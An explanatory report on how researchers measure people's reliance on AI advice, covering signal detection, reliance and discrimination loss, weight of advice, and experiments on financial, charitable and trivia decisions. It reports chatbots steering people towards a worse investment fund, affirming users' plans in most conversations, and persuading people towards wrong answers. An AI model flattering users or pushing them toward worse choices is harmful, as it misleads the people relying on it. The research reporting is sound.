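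The check shows that participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study barely distinguished right advice from wrong when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Their average RSR was 71.87% and their average RAIR was 29.59%, which add up to about 101%. This means they accepted about 30% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants rejected most advice, whether it was right or wrong.

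Schemmer and colleagues also set a separate standard for appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. Ruth does not meet it because her score of 68 with the assistant's help is below the assistant's own 70, although that help raised her score by 18 points. The participants in the hotel experiment did not meet it either.

### Telling advice apart, and leaning towards it

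Ruth accepts 75% of the right advice that contradicts her and 60% of the wrong advice. These figures depend on both how well she tells right advice from wrong and how willing she is to accept advice in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) then used it to analyse advice-taking.

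The theory assumes that each piece of advice makes some impression on Ruth, from very dubious to very convincing. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the impressions overlap. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, measures how well she can tell them apart. This distance is called d′ ("d-prime"). Ruth accepts any advice whose impression passes a threshold, and the position of that threshold is her bias, c. With H for the share of right advice she accepts and F for the share of wrong advice she accepts,

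d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. For Ruth, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is about 0.42 and c about −0.46. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting.

A d′ of 0 would mean that she could not tell correct advice from incorrect advice at all. At 0.42, if she compared a correct piece of advice with an incorrect one, she would find the correct one more convincing about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

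Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and news headlines. The participants in these studies were about as good as Ruth at telling right advice from wrong, but they tended to keep their own answers, whereas she tended to accept the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. If Ruth accepted advice at those rates, she would score about 60 on her test instead of 68.

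The right remedy depends on whether people take too much or too little advice overall, or have trouble telling which advice is right. In the pooled data on hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, and Berger and colleagues calculate that people would have done much better simply by taking more advice. In judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, the AI was right 84% of the time and people 88%. Taking more or less advice overall would have helped little on that task, and people needed to become better at spotting which advice was right.

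The best bias also depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to checking AI-assisted work, describes over-reliance as "a criterion too lenient for the stakes". In its standard form, the theory recommends accepting advice when the impression it makes is sufficiently more likely to come from right advice than from wrong. The required ratio is

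(wrong advice / right advice) × (cost of accepting wrong advice / cost of rejecting right advice).

The same habits can be sensible in a quiz but dangerous in decisions about medicine, because the required ratio depends on how much harm each mistake does. In Ruth's disagreements, 20 pieces of advice are wrong and 40 are right. If she loses one point for either accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice, the required ratio is 0.5, and she should accept even rather doubtful advice. If accepting wrong advice about a medicine did five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the ratio would be 2.5. Very few of her impressions would be that clear because her d′ is so low, so she should then reject almost all advice that contradicts her.

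d′ is awkward to calculate for individuals when each ratio is based on few answers. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, each ratio was based on roughly four reviews per participant, because the AI was right on eight reviews and people alone were right only slightly more than half the time. Someone who accepts four out of four pieces of right advice has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, which gives an H of 4.5/5, or 0.90, and a finite z, but the estimate is still based on four answers.

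### Are the two kinds of disagreement comparable?

In a hearing test, the experimenter decides at random when to play the tone, but here Ruth's own first answers help to sort the questions. RAIR covers only questions she got wrong, and RSR only questions she got right. People usually have some sense of when they are guessing. If Ruth switches whenever she feels unsure, without considering whether the advice is good, she will switch more often on the questions she got wrong, and her d′ will be above zero. That score could be mistaken for evidence that she can judge the assistant's advice, when she had judged only her own answers. Knowing when she is unsure is useful, but it would not help her notice a fault in an answer about which she had no opinion.

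The questions the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. Berger and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested an arrangement in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, but sided with the first person only 47% of the time when the first person was right and the AI was wrong. The questions the AI got wrong were evidently harder for people too. A low RSR may therefore partly reflect hard questions, so a researcher who finds that RSR is lower than RAIR cannot conclude that users are gullible.

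Changing the mix of questions can therefore change both ratios. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), high-ability participants had a higher RAIR and RSR on complex cases than on simple ones. Two studies with different questions could report different ratios even if their participants were equally good at using advice.

### What each fault costs

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it on the right occasions, and measures both in lost points. This resolves a conflict in the usual definitions. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. But when researchers count mistakes in such experiments, they often find that most of the loss came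 from accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance.

They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the user goes with the AI. Ruth's is 42 out of 60, or 70%. They then compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers and uses that information as well as possible. If the information is enough to identify every right answer, the ideal decision-maker scores 90 and follows the AI on 40 disagreements. Ruth follows it on 42, so by this definition she overrelies slightly.

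To find out what those two extra acceptances cost, Guo and colleagues make the ideal decision-maker follow the AI exactly as often as the user did. With 42 acceptances to use, the best choice is to take all 40 pieces of right advice and waste the other 2 on wrong advice. The resulting score is 88, which is what Omar got. Ruth's loss of 22 points therefore has two parts:

Reliance loss = 90 − 88 = 2 points

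Discrimination loss = 88 − 68 = 20 points

Guo and colleagues divide both figures by the most a person could improve on the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. Here, that maximum improvement is 90 − 70 = 20 points, so Ruth's reliance loss is 0.10 and her discrimination loss is 1.00.

This result is easy to miss when looking only at RSR. A teacher who learned that Ruth accepted 60% of the wrong advice that contradicted her might tell her to trust the assistant less. Suppose she did, but got no better at telling right advice from wrong, so that her d′ stayed the same. With no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice, she would accept about 58% of right advice and 42% of wrong advice, and her score would fall from 68 to about 65.

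Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team suspected that explanations hadn't improved performance because they led people to rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but the reliance loss was very small compared with the discrimination loss, so they mainly needed help to see which recommendations to accept.

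In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others followed the judge-advisor procedure and made their own predictions first. Those who made their own predictions first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This suggests that the procedure can bring people closer to the right overall level of reliance without making them better at choosing when to rely on the AI. Results from the procedure may therefore not apply to people who see the AI's answer immediately.

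The split depends heavily on what the ideal decision-maker could have known. Suppose no one could achieve a d′ above 0.42 with the information available in Ruth's test. The best policy would then be to accept about 95% of opposing advice, which would score just over 70. Ruth accepted only 70% of it, so she would be underrelying, and her entire loss, now only about 2 points, would count as reliance loss. Guo and colleagues recognise that the benchmark is hard to estimate when every question is different, because a researcher who knows the correct answers can easily overestimate what the ideal decision-maker could achieve. They therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

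### When the answer is a number

Guo and colleagues' measure assumes that the user ends up with either their own answer or the AI's. With an estimate, people can settle anywhere in between. The usual measure in that case is weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ruth guesses that a new boiler will cost £2,000, the assistant estimates £3,000, and she settles on £2,500. She has moved £500 of the £1,000 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. A negative weight means she moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means she moved past it.

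The weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced Ruth, but not whether it should have, because the formula does not include the true price. If the boiler costs £3,000, the advice halved her error. If it costs £2,000, her first estimate was right and the advice made her final estimate wrong by £500. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases.

Weight of advice gives researchers more information than a final estimate can. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final estimate may be close to a model's prediction for different reasons. A person who moved a long way towards the prediction has a high weight of advice, while one who started near it and hardly moved does not.

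To judge whether a weight is appropriate, researchers need to know how accurate each source is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how to convert a weight w on the advice into the ratio w/(1 − w), which is how precise the user appears to think the advice is relative to her own estimate. Precision here is the inverse of variance. Ruth's weight of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, so she treated the assistant's estimate as being as precise as hers. If the assistant's typical error is half the size of hers, its precision is four times hers. The best weight would then be 4/5, or 0.8, and her 0.5 would be too low, provided that their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low.

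The measure can give extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. If Ruth first guesses £2,950, is advised £3,000 and settles on £3,100, the weight is 150/50, or 3, although she changed her estimate by only £150. If her first guess is exactly £3,000, the formula divides by zero. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes an alternative that divides the size of the user's move by the sum of that move and the distance still left to the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, and is 0.6 for the £3,100 estimate. But the alternative ignores whether the user moved toward the advice or away from it. If Ruth started at £2,000, was advised £3,000 and went down to £1,500, the original formula would give −0.5, while the alternative would give 0.25, the same result as if she had moved a quarter of the way toward the advice.

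### Which measures researchers choose

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 studies reported. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance. Ten used RAIR, 9 used RSR, 8 used agreement fraction, and 8 used switch fraction. Only one used weight of advice. The review's appendix inverts the formula for this measure, which makes the weight undefined instead of 0 when a user ignores the advice. Twenty studies had participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, at least in some experiments.

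Studies that use the same word may not be counting the same thing. Raees and Papangelis distinguish an older approach, which compares final decisions with the AI's advice, from Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which also takes the first answer into account. The older approach counts Ruth as overreliant on the 10 questions where she and the assistant made the same mistake from the start. The formulas in the review's appendix use yet another denominator, all initial disagreements. On Ruth's test, the three methods give very different results:

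| What the researcher divides by | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All questions where the AI was wrong, or right | 22/30 = 73% | 10/70 = 14% |
| Only those where the user was first right, or first wrong | 12/20 = 60% | 10/40 = 25% |
| All initial disagreements | 12/60 = 20% | 10/60 = 17% |

Overreliance looks five times as common as underreliance by the first method, but the two are nearly equal by the last. A third approach in the review, which Cabitza and colleagues developed to study how technology dominates its users, makes the vocabulary even more confusing. When a user abandons a wrong answer for the AI's right one, Schemmer and colleagues call the switch correct AI reliance, but the term for it in the dominance approach is "beneficial over-reliance".

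The choice of measure can also decide whether an intervention appears to work. In the 2024 experiment *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style*, participants whose explanations included similar examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only which features had influenced the AI. They also had a lower RSR than participants who saw no explanation. The examples would therefore look helpful in a study that reported only RAIR and harmful in one that reported only RSR. Together, the results suggest that the examples made people more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

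When an AI is right more often than not, accepting its advice more often can raise even a score that combines both sides, without any improvement in judgment. If Ruth kept her d′ of 0.42 but accepted 89% of right advice and 79% of wrong advice, her score would rise from 68 to almost 70. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that draws on several kinds of data, found that adding written explanations raised the overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people were no better at overriding wrong advice with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart.

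Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting the results for right and wrong advice separately, along with the number of cases behind each. Chatbots are harder to assess because nearly all of these measures depend on classing each answer as right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had mostly used the measures for classification tasks and had done little to adapt them to generative AI. An assistant might correctly tell Ruth that ibuprofen can relieve back pain but fail to mention her blood pressure tablets. If she believed what it said and then asked a pharmacist about her tablets, she would have relied on the answer sensibly, but neither RAIR nor RSR can record this.

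## Does seeking an AI's advice mean trusting or following it?

Ratios such as RAIR apply once the user already has an answer. Most figures on how widely people use AI concern an earlier step, because they count people who asked it something. Suppose Ruth has £5,000 in savings and wonders how much of it to invest. She chooses whether to ask for advice, then whether to ask an AI assistant, a financial adviser or her sister, and then how much of the answer to act on. She may have a different reason for each choice, and trust in whoever she asks is only one possible reason.

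### How researchers observe each choice

The simplest way to study whether people seek an AI's advice is to put an optional AI button beside each question and count how often they press it. Pressing it has almost no downside in most experiments, so a request shows little more than a willingness to look at an answer. Ruth might press the button even if she thought the assistant had only a one-in-three chance of helping.

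Researchers can find out whom people would ask for advice by letting them choose an adviser or by having them rate their preference between advisers. A choice is stronger evidence because it has consequences for the person, but a rating can also show how strong the preference is.

Studies of what people do with an answer are most informative when the decision affects their pay. Lee and See's definition of trust requires that a person has something to lose, and tying pay to the decision creates a small risk of loss. Researchers measure how far each person moved towards the advice, usually as the weight of advice, or compare the decisions of people with and without advice. These two methods can give different results. If an adviser persuades Ruth to invest £500 more and Omar £500 less, both have followed the advice, but their average investment hasn't changed.

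Asking people whether they would follow advice is a poor substitute for observing whether they do. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) had 285 US adults rate advice on invented financial decisions. Trust was the strongest correlate of intended reliance, defined as feeling comfortable about following the advice, and the full statistical model accounted for 82.9% of the variation in intended reliance. In the TAIGHA study, trust ratings accounted for only a small part of the variation in who switched to the AI's advice. The tasks differ, but when people rate trust and intended reliance on the same form, the two ratings probably measure much the same thing.

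### Preferring a human and using the AI's advice anyway

Many people say they would rather get advice from a person than from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, tested whether this aversion affects what people do with advice. Their three investment experiments involved about 1,250 people, according to the Russian news article *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?") (Antipov, 2026).

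*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) describes what appear to be the first two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. Participants rated their preference for an adviser from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). They then played an investment game with real payments, which lasted 32 rounds in one experiment and 26 in the other. In each round, they chose an amount to invest, saw advice from an AI or a human, and then chose a final amount.

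Participants slightly preferred human advice, with an average preference score of 56.78. On average, they moved a little less than halfway towards the recommended amount (a weight of advice of 0.43). The researchers found no difference between the weight people gave to human and AI advice, and the larger experiment replicated this result.

Preferences did have some effect, since people who strongly preferred one kind of adviser gave more weight to its advice. But a person's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted advice-taking better than their preference did. Musso and Kappes point out that a preference, unlike advice-taking, is a comparison. Ruth may prefer her sister's advice to the assistant's and still think the assistant's is worth having, and only one adviser is available during the game. *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей, установили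 ученые*, a news report by the Ukrainian outlet Ракурс, offers a similar explanation, that people's dislike of AI matters less to them than how useful they think the advice is.

Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, found an even wider gap between choosing an adviser and following one. In three paid experiments, 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's more often, yet most chose the professional when given the choice. A preference for human advisers can therefore limit how much AI advice people receive, but it does little to stop them from following the advice they do receive.

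Being able to seek advice without following it matters most when the advice is bad. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better deal. According to a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), the better fund was not immediately obvious, and the 3,700 participants earned more if they invested better. An AI chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot's influence was no weaker when participants learned that it belonged to a bank with an interest in the outcome. Paid human advisers also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

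### Better ratings and the same donations

In an experiment published in November 2026, people thought more highly of AI advice than of human advice, but neither had a detectable effect on what they did. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize with a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. If a participant won, the researchers would carry out the split that person had chosen. Before choosing, some participants discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it in a live text chat with another participant, and some did not discuss it with anyone.

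People rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy than the human one (by 0.92 standard deviations) and found its advice more convincing by almost as much. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences between these averages was statistically significant.

This result does not establish that AI advice has no effect. The reported test statistic implies that, compared with no advice, AI advice could plausibly have lowered the average donation by up to about £10 or raised it by up to about £1. In the study's own Bayesian analysis, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice made no difference as if it made one. The evidence that human and AI advice led to similar donations was somewhat stronger, with the data 5.2 times as likely if there was no difference between them.

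The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Musso and Kappes | Maier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | How much to invest, over 26 or 32 rounds | How to split one prize with a charity |
| Advice | A recommendation in each round | One live conversation |
| Preference | Which kind of adviser people would rather have | Ratings of the adviser they had just talked to |
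| Influence | How far each person moved towards the advice | Difference in average donations between groups |
| Participants | 138 and 578 | 572, including those who acted as advisers |

The preferences hardly conflict, because the researchers asked different questions. People in the investment game compared two kinds of adviser in general. In the donation experiment, each person rated a single conversation, and the human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge of charities. They wrote an average of 64.5 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI, and shared fewer facts and reasons. A financial professional might have earned better ratings. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had, although the main results were the same among those who did.

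The AI had a smaller effect on donations than human advisers did, plausibly because it agreed with people more often. It affirmed what they were already planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged them outright. An adviser who approves of someone's plan gives them little reason to change it. Agreement may also have contributed to the AI's high trust scores, since people considered advisers less manipulative when they seemed to agree more.

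When human and AI advisers recommended a specific amount, they also recommended almost the same amount on average, £35.90 and £36.70 respectively. The AI gave a specific amount in 64% of conversations and the humans in 33%. Yet when the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how much to donate, it recommended the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues think it adapted to the user's point of view during the conversation. The chatbot in the fund experiment, by contrast, had to promote a particular fund whatever the user initially thought.

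Averages could also have hidden some influence, as with Ruth and Omar's investments. If some people raised their donations after a conversation and others lowered them, the changes could cancel out in the group averages. But people in the advice groups also gave an initial amount, which strongly predicted their final one, so most of them probably didn't change it much.

Advice can influence moral judgments, so people don't necessarily rely only on their own values when a question, such as how much to donate, has no correct answer. Landes and colleagues (2026) found that people revised their moral judgments about equally after advice from an AI and from a human, although they rated human advisers as more trustworthy. The investment and donation results may differ because of the subject, the amount of disagreement or the format of the advice, but neither team varied these separately, so it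 is unclear how much each matters. It is also unclear why donations did not rise towards the roughly £36 that advisers recommended on average.

### Asking because nobody will judge you

People may ask an AI more often than they ask a person, even when they trust the person more. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared human and AI-generated explanations, some correct and some not, of electrical engineering topics and talked through their judgments. The researchers first showed the explanations without labels, then labelled the sources correctly in one round and swapped the labels in another.

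The students thought teaching assistants knew the subject and understood where learners get stuck, but avoided asking them for fear of seeming incompetent or being a nuisance. They used AI heavily, even though they expected it to make things up and to be weak at maths. One said, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me," and admitted to using it more than was probably wise. Another, who considered AI terrible at maths, said it was the only option when they were stuck at two in the morning.

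Pal and colleagues describe this as low trust and high reliance. But the students mostly described seeking advice. A student who asks an AI at night, doubts the answer and checks it in the textbook has used the AI without relying on it much. The interviews don't show how often these students adopted the AI's answers, or how often the answers they adopted were wrong.

This qualitative study of eight volunteers from one field cannot show how common the pattern is. The researchers relied on students' accounts of their AI use rather than logging it. The interviews also do not separate students' wish to avoid embarrassment from the convenience of an AI that is available when teaching assistants are asleep. Still, the study offers an explanation that a usage count would miss. A university that saw its students asking chatbots hundreds of questions a week might conclude that they trusted chatbots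 more than staff, when some of them were just embarrassed to ask staff.

If students ask an AI for help because they want to avoid being judged, warnings about its errors may lower their trust without changing how often they ask. Pal and colleagues suggest letting students contact human helpers anonymously and offering AI systems that help them prepare a question for a teaching assistant.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

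Someone who isn't sure can also decline to answer. For Ruth, that might mean leaving the ibuprofen in the cupboard until she has talked to a pharmacist. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, to test how having an AI answer available affects people's willingness to decline.

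The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI would get wrong. All six concerned minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text seldom mentions such details, so a language model trained mostly on text is likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Three stronger models were often right, but all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

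Participants typed their own answers and could always decline. The researchers counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as declining, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. In the first experiment, participants who could send each question to the AI declined 6% of the time, compared with 36% for those without the AI. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time, participants declined 3% of the time with the AI and 44% without it.

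The remaining three experiments also tested the effect of money. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In two of these experiments, people with access to the AI could request its advice, and in the last it appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined: without AI / with AI | Correct: without AI / with AI | Average requests out of 6 |
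|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, payment explained once | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% | 5.44 |
| | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% | 4.93 |
| Advice on request, payment reminder with every question | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% | 5.27 |
| | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% | 4.53 |
| Advice shown automatically, payment reminder with every question | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% | Not applicable |
| | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% | Not applicable |

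Access to the AI reduced the number of correct answers as well as the number of questions people declined. In the experiment with advice on request and payment reminders, people with neither money at stake nor access to the AI gave 28 correct answers and 40 wrong ones per 100 questions, and declined the other 32. With the AI, they gave 11 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, and declined only 2. The drop in declined questions accounts for 30 of the 47 extra wrong answers, and the other 17 match the drop in correct answers. Some people must therefore have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed.

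People were more confident but less accurate with the AI. The researchers measured confidence only in the experiment that explained the payment once. With no money at stake, people without the AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of questions right. These figures are close, although a confidence rating isn't exactly a probability. With the AI, average confidence was 75.9 and people got 10% right. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, since people without the AI declined to answer less often in this experiment than in the others. The researchers dropped the confidence question afterwards.

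Money made people somewhat more careful. Out of six possible requests for advice, they made 0.50 fewer in one experiment and 0.74 fewer in the other, but still asked about at least three-quarters of the questions. Those with access to the AI also gave more correct answers when money was at stake. In the two experiments with reminders, they declined about six percentage points more often. The researchers had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no significant evidence of this.

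When people can choose whether to see an AI's advice, higher accuracy may mean only that they asked for it less often. The experiment with automatic advice rules out that explanation because everyone saw the AI's answer. The share of correct answers still doubled from 7% to 14% when money was at stake, so people must have followed the advice less often. Marcoccia and colleagues infer this from accuracy and did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere.

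The incentive still fell well short of undoing the damage. With advice on request and payment reminders, the average results work out to a loss over six questions of about 3 cents for people without the AI and 36 cents for those with it, whereas people who declined every question would have lost nothing.

People declined about as rarely when advice appeared automatically as when they had to request it, so the effect does not require seeking advice. An AI summary above search results could influence someone who never opens a chatbot in the same way.

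### What wrong advice cannot show about everyday use

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but participants had no obvious way to know that the researchers had picked ones it would fail. Suppose a participant expected the AI to be right 80% of the time, based on her experience with other assistants. Under the payment rule, she would expect to gain an average of 6 cents for each answer she copied and nothing for each question she declined, so copying would be reasonable even though her expectation was mistaken.

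The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how much harm AI does in ordinary use, because that depends on how often it is wrong. If an assistant were right about nine of every ten film questions, people who copied its answers would do far better than the roughly 28% accuracy participants managed alone. Fewer "I don't know" answers would then be mostly a benefit. The researchers acknowledge that no one has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

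The experiments also cannot show whether people can tell right advice from wrong, because the advice was almost never right. Someone who accepts every answer would look the same as someone who usually spots errors but missed these. RAIR and d′ both require cases where the AI is right.

The experiments did not measure trust. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people stopped declining to answer because they trusted the AI, because committing to an answer seemed to have fewer downsides when one was available, or because fluent wording suppressed the doubt that would otherwise have made them pause. The high confidence ratings suggest that people believed many of the answers, but they don't show which explanation is right.

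### What frequent use shows about trust

People can use one source of financial advice more than another but have less confidence in it. Kapadia and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the previous year, in which 73% had used internet research, 32% a professional adviser and 18% an AI tool. Confidence was highest in professional advisers. Their advice costs money and usually requires an appointment, so it isn't surprising that fewer people used them than searched the internet. Usage figures also depend on the question asked. In another survey that Kapadia and colleagues cite, 51% of 4,000 US consumers reported using AI for financial "advice or information".

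Records of what people do after asking an AI are more useful. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, linked investors' questions to an AI assistant with their later trades on a US wealth management platform. Investors started using the assistant at different times, so she could compare portfolio changes among those who had started with changes among those who had not. Adopting the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points, and reduced the expected return that investors lost through poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points.

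These investors made different and, on average, better decisions after they started asking the assistant for advice. But they chose when to start, so the advice may not have caused the change. Someone who had already decided to move into index funds might have opened the assistant for help doing it. The trades also don't show how much the investors trusted the assistant.

Frequent use shows that people expect some benefit from asking, but that benefit may be speed, privacy or a second opinion rather than a correct answer. Someone might ask an assistant for a recipe every evening and still not believe what it says about ibuprofen. Frequent use is better evidence of trust when people have a good alternative, could lose something by being wrong, and act on the answer without checking it. A count of messages doesn't show whether any of these conditions is met.

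## Do users learn how reliable an assistant is?

People who use an assistant every day have many chances to learn how often it is right. To do so, they have to find out whether its answers were correct and attribute the mistakes to the assistant rather than to themselves or bad luck. Otherwise, their expectations may not change even after months of use.

### What learning requires

The better an assistant is, the more answers a user has to check to learn how good it is. Suppose Ruth checks 20 answers from an assistant that is right 95% of the time. The chance that she finds no mistakes is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With an assistant that is right 99% of the time, the chance is about 82%. Finding no mistakes in 20 answers therefore gives her only weak evidence about which of the two she is using, although one makes five times as many mistakes as the other.

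She also needs feedback on outcomes, because she can't learn how reliable the assistant is from answers she never checks, however convincing they sound. Even when she knows an answer was wrong, she may blame herself. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people who judged scenes of AI misbehaviour often faulted the user. One participant complained that the user "did not give clear parameters on what exactly she was looking for". *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 people in total, about mistakes with moral consequences for which a team shared responsibility. Participants held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even if they imagined themselves as that human.

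These were judgments about imagined cases, so they don't show how often people blame themselves in daily use. But if Ruth decides that she asked badly, she will learn from a wrong answer to word her questions better, and she may go on expecting the assistant to be right. It is sometimes fair to blame the question, as in this case, where Ruth left out her blood pressure tablets.

### Five conversations with an adviser

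In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues report four experiments that provide the most direct test of whether people learn from conversations with an assistant. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. (It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight of water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks.) Participants then discussed five of their questions with an adviser in a chat window and answered each one again.

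The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two, or in none. It took the participant's side twice and the opposite side twice. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates at a US university talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and saw the correct answer after every conversation. The fifth question was one they felt very unsure about. Experiment 2 was the same, except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers.

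Because those two experiments took place at different times, the researchers randomly assigned the 420 students in Experiment 3 to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by making the fifth question the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. About half the students talked with the assistant, and the rest saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

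Experiment 4 compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. Of the 386 US adults who took part, 263 received both advice and feedback, and the others gave advice. This time, participants were confident about the fifth question but wrong about it as often as right.

The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
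|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

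When people received feedback, they relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong every time, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce their reliance. The 10-point difference in favour of the always-wrong assistant in Experiment 3 was not statistically significant, and there is no reason to think people prefer bad advice.

Some students without feedback noticed that something was wrong. In Experiment 2, they rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). Yet they had followed both equally often in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of an answer to defend it, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. They may need an outside source to confirm their suspicion.

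### Why the same bad record gave 61% and 21%

In the fifth conversation of Experiment 1, 61% of students followed the always-wrong assistant, although they had already seen it fail four times. In a survey afterwards, the group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In Experiment 3, only 21% followed the assistant after it had failed as many times and they had received the same kind of feedback.

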